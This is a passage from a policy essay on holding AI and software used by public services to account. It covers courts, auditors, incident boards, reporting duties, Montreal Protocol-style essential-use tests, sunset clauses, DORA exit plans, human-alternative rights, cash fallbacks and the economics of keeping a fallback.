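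In England, secrecy helps the prosecution, because a defendant who cannot see inside a program will struggle to cast doubt on it. But in the SyRI case in The Hague, secrecy helped the government lose, and the ruling did not depend on evidence that SyRI had accused an innocent person. If a public body will lose its case without good records, it has a strong reason to keep them and to demand them from its supplier.

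But the judges would have had a harder decision if a service had needed SyRI to run. No benefit payments depended on it, so ending it deprived nobody of an income. A court that found a hospital's X-ray software equally impossible to check would also have to consider the patients waiting for results.

### Five ways to get an answer

Courts, auditors, inspectors, journalists and safety investigators have different powers. Auditors check how public bodies spend money and whether they follow rules, while inspectors, including privacy regulators, look into particular complaints or practices. Their exact powers vary by country.

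| | What they can compel | Usual speed | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Documents, testimony and an end to the practice | Years | Someone has to afford a case, and may win only for themselves |
| Auditors | A public body's records | Months, sometimes more than a year | They can usually only recommend |
| Inspectors | Records and answers; some can order a stop | Months to years | They may lack staff or independence |
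| Journalists | Nothing, though they can request public records | Sometimes days or weeks after publication | They need a source, and public interest fades |
| Safety investigators | Equipment, data and testimony, if the law allows | Weeks for the first facts, a year or more for the causes | They usually wait for an accident, and can only recommend |

None of them is both fast and powerful, so they achieve the most when one takes over from another. Redden and colleagues found that almost every critical official review came with critical press coverage. For example, Canadian privacy commissioners began investigating the facial recognition company Clearview AI after media reports, and the company stopped offering its service in Canada. In Los Angeles, a community group researched two predictive policing programs and asked the police force's inspector general to review them. His office found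 a range of problems, and the police dropped one program in 2019 and the other in 2020.

If journalists do not pick up a story, the others may never hear of it. This is more likely when the victims are few, poor or unaware that software was involved. It is also more likely when an algorithm caused the harm, since experiments suggest that people are less outraged by a biased program than by a biased manager.

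### After a crash and after an outage

Under international rules, a state must investigate a serious aviation accident even if no journalist or victim pushes for it. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigated the Uber crash, does this work. It is separate from the regulator, so it can criticise the regulator's conduct as well. It can also demand documents and testimony.

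The board also has evidence to work with because the law requires airliners to carry recorders. It usually publishes the first facts within about a month and its conclusions a year or two later. Nobody can use its finding about the cause of a crash as evidence in a US lawsuit for damages, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to fight it. The board cannot order anyone to act on its recommendations, but it publishes them, so people can see when a regulator ignores one.

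The US government set up something similar for computer networks in February 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board brought together experts from government and business to investigate serious attacks and recommend improvements. It produced three detailed reports, according to the news site Krebs on Security. But the board could not compel companies to give evidence. As SecurityInfoWatch's *Trump administration disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* (2025) notes, it was also created by executive order, which a later president can undo without Congress.

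President Trump's administration dismissed all 15 members of the board in January 2025, while they were examining the Salt Typhoon attacks. Chinese hackers had broken into as many as eight telecommunications companies in those attacks, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security also ended the membership of its other advisory boards, including one on AI safety. In May, four senators wrote to the department asking it to bring the cyber board back, and complained that it had already had more than four months to do so (Falls Church News-Press, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). The board has apparently been empty since the dismissals.

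Politicians had to improvise when Microsoft, air traffic control, a large bank and the National Security Agency all suffered failures within a week in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, planned a call with industry and suggested that companies warn their customers before large software updates. "We're not pressuring the industry to do it," he said. Senator Chuck Schumer wanted a team of intelligence professionals to test the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December. In Common Dreams' *'We Demand Transparency and Investigations,' Says Ramirez as Digital Breakdowns, Cyberattacks Proliferate* (2026), Congresswoman Delia Ramirez promised to investigate if she came to lead the relevant committee.

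Even the basic question of whether outages had become more common got only an informal answer. Rob Karas, an official at the government's cybersecurity agency, said his team had "quietly" compared that week with the previous 52 and found that outages were up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). A permanent investigator could routinely publish such figures and the method behind them.

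The old board might not have investigated these failures, since it concentrated on attacks and most of the November failures seem to have been accidents. It also produced only about one report a year. But it could have looked for weaknesses that several organisations shared.

### Duties to report and to audit

An investigator can act only if somebody reports the problem. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted, requires the developer of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

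The Act also covers services that use high-risk AI. A hospital or benefits office that identifies a serious incident will have to tell both the developer and the authorities, but not until December 2027 at the earliest, because lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers. They must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, such as someone being injured because a developer lost control of a model. If a model wrote a misleading summary and a woman lost her benefit, its developer would have nothing to report under the law. Developers are probably the best source on the extreme dangers the law covers, but everyday harm appears first in the services that use the models.

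The UK has no general AI law. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) proposes that public bodies and their suppliers be required to report incidents and that systems be audited regularly while in use. He also wants an independent regulator that answers to Parliament, and suggests commissioning technical experts to help people who challenge a system in court. His main reason is that people should not have to discover and fight faulty systems themselves.

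Audits and incident reports are not substitutes for each other. The caseworker who read only the summary cannot report an error she never saw, and the woman may think her doctor's letter was not good enough. Suppose the software distorts one letter in 200. An auditor who compared 600 randomly chosen letters with their summaries, and recognised every distortion, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor found one, the supplier would have to explain an error in its product, and the ministry would have a reason to look for other people it had wrongly refused.

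## Rules that make continued use conditional

An auditor who finds that software distorts claimants' letters can embarrass the ministry, but the ministry may keep the software anyway, because permission to use it usually lasts until someone withdraws it. Some laws instead make permission lapse unless the user shows again that the use is necessary, or require the user to keep proving that it could cope if the system failed. The best-documented example comes from environmental law.

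### The essential-use test

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty in force since 1989, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs propelled the spray in asthma inhalers, so an immediate ban would have left patients without medicine. In 1992 the member countries agreed on a test for essential uses, set out in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Decision IV/25*. A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", and if there is no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

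A country that wants an exemption must apply months before the members' annual meeting. Experts on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel review the application, and the members decide. Even for an essential use, the country must take every economically feasible step to use less, and it may produce more of the chemical only if existing stocks are insufficient. The panel also has to say what would make alternatives available sooner and which uses no longer qualify for an exemption.

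In the late 1990s manufacturers used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make around 500 million inhalers, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998). Some countries wanted exemptions for inhalers up to 2004. TEAP (1998) supported the quantities that Australia, the European Union, Poland and the United States had requested, but only for 1999 and 2000, and only if they reported their stockpiles. Governments also had to write plans for moving patients to other inhalers. In the UK Parliament, a minister forecast that Europe would have an adequate range of alternatives within two to five years (Hansard, 1999).

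The table's figures on essential use exemptions, most of which were for CFCs, come from UNEP's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*. The table also includes requests to use methyl bromide, taken from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). Methyl bromide is a pesticide that also damages the ozone layer. Richer countries banned it from 2005, with a similar exemption for "critical" uses.

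| Year | Essential-use exemptions (tonnes) | Requests to use methyl bromide (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 14,281 | No ban yet |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 18,700 |
| 2010 | 2,488 | 4,044 |
| 2015 | 338 | 917 |
| 2018 | 65 | 299 |

The decline was uneven. Essential-use exemptions rose from 682 tonnes in 2009 to 2,488 in 2010, probably because the ban on CFCs first applied to developing countries that year and they needed exemptions for the first time. Requests for methyl bromide also rose in 2015, when its ban began to apply to developing countries. The last exemption for CFCs was for 2015. For 2025, only Canada asked for methyl bromide, requesting 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery.

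These figures don't prove that the test caused the decline, since alternatives might have replaced the chemicals anyway. But the prospect of losing an exemption gave manufacturers a strong reason to develop alternatives. Many of the new inhalers used hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

### How users get round it

The easiest way to avoid the critical-use test is to have a use that it doesn't cover. According to UNEP's *Methyl bromide*, countries may use the pesticide without limit to kill pests in traded goods, provided they report it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) puts this use at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, roughly 2,000 times the amount that passed the test that year. It also records that Sri Lanka first reported 34 tonnes of banned consumption for 2024, weighted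 by damage to ozone, then corrected the figure to zero because the pesticide had been for traded goods. The correction may well be right, but it turned a possible violation into a permitted use with no change in how the pesticide had been used.

Another gap is that only countries applying for an exemption must declare their stocks of methyl bromide. TEAP estimates that countries may hold about 1,000 tonnes that they do not have to report. It therefore warns that fewer exemption requests are not direct evidence that farmers have switched to alternatives.

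### The European version

The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024) extends the idea to the most harmful chemicals in general, such as those that cause cancer. The test applies to a particular use of a chemical, not to a whole product or service. For example, a chemical may be essential in a surgical lamp but not in a living room lamp.

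An alternative is acceptable if it is safer and performs well enough for society's purposes, even if it performs less well than the chemical. The Commission leaves lawmakers to decide in each law how much cost should count. It recommends time limits and reviews in most cases, and says laws could require users to have a *substitution plan* with dates and steps for moving to something else. The test is not binding until lawmakers write it into specific laws.

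### Testing a triage tool

Suppose an emergency department uses software to question arriving patients and rank them by urgency. Nobody has checked its accuracy there. The managers say the department cannot cope without it.

A hospital department that uses AI to rank patients would first have to say when it needs the software. On weekdays at most 15 patients arrive each hour, and the two triage nurses can assess 24. On weekend nights 20 arrive each hour, and the only triage nurse can assess 12. Patients' health depends on quick ranking at any hour, but on weekdays the nurses can do it themselves, so the department needs the software only on weekend nights.

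An inspector would next ask whether nurses elsewhere in the hospital could help, much as the ozone treaty makes countries use up their stocks first. If none could, the department might get permission to use the software on weekend nights for one year. In return, a nurse could be required to see anyone with chest pain immediately, whatever the software's ranking, and the hospital to try to hire a second nurse for those shifts. After a year, the department would have to reapply and report on the hiring efforts.

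But the ozone treaty deals with chemicals known to be harmful, whereas the triage software may be good for patients. If a proper trial showed that the software recognised heart attacks sooner than the nurses did, the test would still ban it on weekdays, because the nurses are an adequate alternative, and patients would die as a result. The test therefore suits software that is unverified or known to injure people. A hospital with software that works shouldn't have to prove that it is indispensable, though the hospital still needs a plan for when the software fails.

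A temporary exemption can also do more damage when the alternative to the exempted technology is human staff. Drug companies could develop new inhalers while patients kept using the old ones, but a hospital department that relies on software for a year may lose the nurses it would need to stop using it.

Unlike CFCs, software can change overnight under the same name when a supplier replaces the model, so a permission would have to specify the version and what happens when the supplier updates it. Inspectors would also need a measure of dependence other than the tonnes used for CFCs. They could count the patients whom the software ranks without a nurse's assessment, or estimate how much of the service would be missing a week after the software was withdrawn.

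### Permissions that run out

An expiry date can be useful even without the full essential-use test. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes "sunset clauses" for public-sector AI that poses a high risk to human rights. Permission to use such a system would end after a set period unless a regulator approved the system again, taking account of updates to it, its effects on the public and changes in the law. He would also limit each approval to a stated purpose, so an office with permission to use a model for sorting letters could not start using it to look for fraud.

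European medicine law already makes the continued use of some drugs conditional. Before a drug's trials are complete, a company can get conditional approval for it if it meets an urgent need. The approval lasts a year, and to renew it the company must report on the studies it promised to finish.

Renewal is only worthwhile if it is based on new evidence. If each test takes nearly 600 hours, like the one for sepsis software, a hospital with ten such systems and yearly renewals would need three or four full-time staff just to check records. A regulator could reduce this work by requiring yearly tests only for systems that can injure people or cut off their income. It could require tests of other systems every few years, and of any system after a major update.

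A service may also let its fallback disappear and then tell the regulator that refusal would be a disaster. The ozone treaty's members reduced this problem by deciding how much to allow each time, not just whether to allow it. Under their rules for methyl bromide, later requests should also avoid any increase except in unforeseen circumstances. A regulator could similarly let the emergency department use its software on every weekend night in the first year, half of them in the second and none in the third. If the nurses could not cope without it, the regulator would find out on a few nights while the software was still available.

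### Exit plans in finance

Financial regulators assume that suppliers will fail and require firms to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires firms to have a strategy for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. A clause quoted by Unified Compliance requires exit plans to be comprehensive, documented and "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically". Contracts must also provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves elsewhere.

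Shelby points out that these rules cover AI because it is part of a firm's technology. He distinguishes three kinds of dependence on an AI system. In the first, the firm can change suppliers; in the second, it can carry on in a slower or simpler way; in the third, it has no way to continue. A bank that replaces fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model has the second kind of dependence if it keeps the old rules up to date, and the third if it scraps them.

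A plan for changing AI suppliers does not preserve the ability to work without AI, and neither did the US State Department's switch from one chatbot to another. Plans that seem sound on their own can also conflict. If five banks all intend to move to the same second supplier, and it has capacity for only one, the other four cannot carry out their plans.

The UK deals with both problems, at least in part. Financial firms there must decide how much disruption each important service could tolerate and show that they can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. Shelby wants the limit to cover wrong answers as well as outages. Under a separate regime for critical third parties, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the financial system. Regulators can then set rules for the supplier itself, and they can also see how many firms use it. When Shelby wrote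 in July 2026, the big AI and cloud companies had not yet been designated, though observers expected them to be.

Firms can evade these rules by writing a plan and never testing it. Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)* says early inspections led by the European Central Bank often found exit strategies that were too generic and untested. This is weak evidence because Orbiq has a commercial interest in the problem, but one would expect this failure. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* relays a warning from another company, Copla, that a firm may have the legal right to end a contract but no practical way to do so. Shelby calls a documented fallback without staff "fictional" and says firms should treat finding one as a serious failing.

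Regular tests might also keep people in practice. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures raised human capability 2.7-fold, but nobody has observed an effect of that size in a real workplace.

### The right to a human alternative

The law can let people ask for the fallback themselves instead of relying on an inspector to check it. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by a machine. If the exception is based on a contract or the person's consent, they can still ask for a human to intervene. This is narrower than a right to have a person do the work from the start, because the human might not step in until after the software has decided.

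A full right to a human alternative might preserve only a few of the staff a service would need in an outage. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a day with software, and 2% of claimants ask for a person. If a caseworker can decide 20 claims a day, the office needs ten caseworkers for those requests, but 500 if the software fails. The ten could train others and notice when the software starts making odd decisions, but they could not run the service.

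The office can also discourage people from using the right. If a decision takes one day by software and six weeks by caseworker, hardly anyone who needs money for rent will ask for a caseworker. The law would have to limit the difference in waiting time, or the number of requests would be a poor measure of what claimants want.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott is sceptical of protections that depend on individuals to opt out, complain or appeal, because such protections leave the public to police the state's systems. This is a good reason not to rely on them alone. But some people have needs that no form covers, and they may want to deal with a person even if the software is lawful and usually correct.

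### Cash as a fallback

The Nordic countries, where most people pay by card or phone, have laws that protect cash. In Denmark, staffed shops generally have to accept it, though they may refuse it late at night. Since October 2024, Norway has let customers pay up to 20,000 kroner in cash in most staffed shops. Sweden instead requires its largest banks to provide enough places to withdraw cash that no more than 0.3% of the population lives over 25 kilometres from one.

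These laws are not about AI, but cash would let people buy food if the software that screens card payments failed. They also show that every step of a fallback has to work. Sweden's law required banks to provide cash but did not require shops to accept it, and the country's central bank has since called for sellers of essential goods to accept it. Shops in Norway and Denmark must accept cash, but that is of little use to a customer who cannot find a cash machine.

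Banks and shops have to pay for machines, secure transport and staff time even when few customers use cash. Norwegian and Danish laws exempt unstaffed premises from the duty to accept cash, so a shop can escape the duty by replacing its staff with self-service. The duty therefore covers fewer shops as automation spreads.

### What a fallback is worth

Suppose that a hospital has a 10% chance each year of suddenly losing its AI system. Without a fallback, the loss would cost everyone affected £50 million in total. With one, it would cost £10 million. The fallback saves £40 million when the system fails, so on average it is worth

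0.10 × (50 − 10) = £4 million a year

A fallback that costs £3 million a year is therefore a good investment for society. But suppose the hospital bears a quarter of the loss, and patients, their employers and neighbouring hospitals bear the rest. The fallback then saves the hospital £1 million a year on average, so a manager who considers only the hospital's budget will turn it down.

In theory, making the hospital compensate everyone else would correct the calculation. But the money might come out of patient care, and a private provider might go bankrupt before paying. If a company has only £15 million to lose, a failure costs it £15 million without a fallback and £10 million with one. The fallback is worth only £500,000 a year to the company, however large the harm to others. Regulators therefore have good reason to require the fallback, or pay for part of it, before a failure happens.

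The same arithmetic shows the value of testing. If an untried fallback works only half the time, it is worth £2 million a year instead of £4 million. If regular drills raise its chance of working to 90%, they add £1.6 million a year and are worth up to that amount. The 10% chance of failure is the hardest number to estimate, but a manager can instead calculate the lowest chance that would justify the fallback. If the fallback costs £3 million a year, that is 7.5%.

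### Three objections

Conditional rules may keep useful tools from people who need them, but the history of inhalers suggests that this is avoidable. Exemptions for CFCs in inhalers continued until 2015, more than two decades after the Montreal Protocol's members agreed on the test for essential uses. A regulator can likewise let a service keep its software running during a review, unless there is evidence of serious harm. New tools are harder, because patients who never get one don't appear in any record of the delay. For new tools, a short provisional permission that requires the service to collect evidence would do less harm than a long wait.

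Small organisations may not have the staff to prepare an application. Even US agencies with a single high-impact AI system missed their deadline for safeguards. Under the ozone treaty, governments applied on behalf of farms and factories, and one panel assessed the alternatives for everyone, so each user did not have to do its own research. Developing countries also got more time. If 50 small hospitals use the same sepsis software, testing it separately at 600 hours each would take 30,000 hours. A full test at five of them and a 60-hour check at the other 45 would take 5,700 hours.

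Renewals can also become a formality, and the record on methyl bromide is mixed. Reviewers refused some requests, and for 2008 countries got 6,990 of the 8,298 tonnes they asked for. But from 2014 to 2021 Canada asked for exactly 5.261 tonnes every year for its strawberry plants, which suggests the application had become routine. The requests then began to fall, and UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8* records Canada's commitment not to ask for an exemption for 2026. In 2024 the committee that reviewed these requests had 18 members and one application to consider. A regulator with thousands of AI systems to review would be far more likely to approve applications without reading them, so it should examine fewer systems and require new local results for each one.
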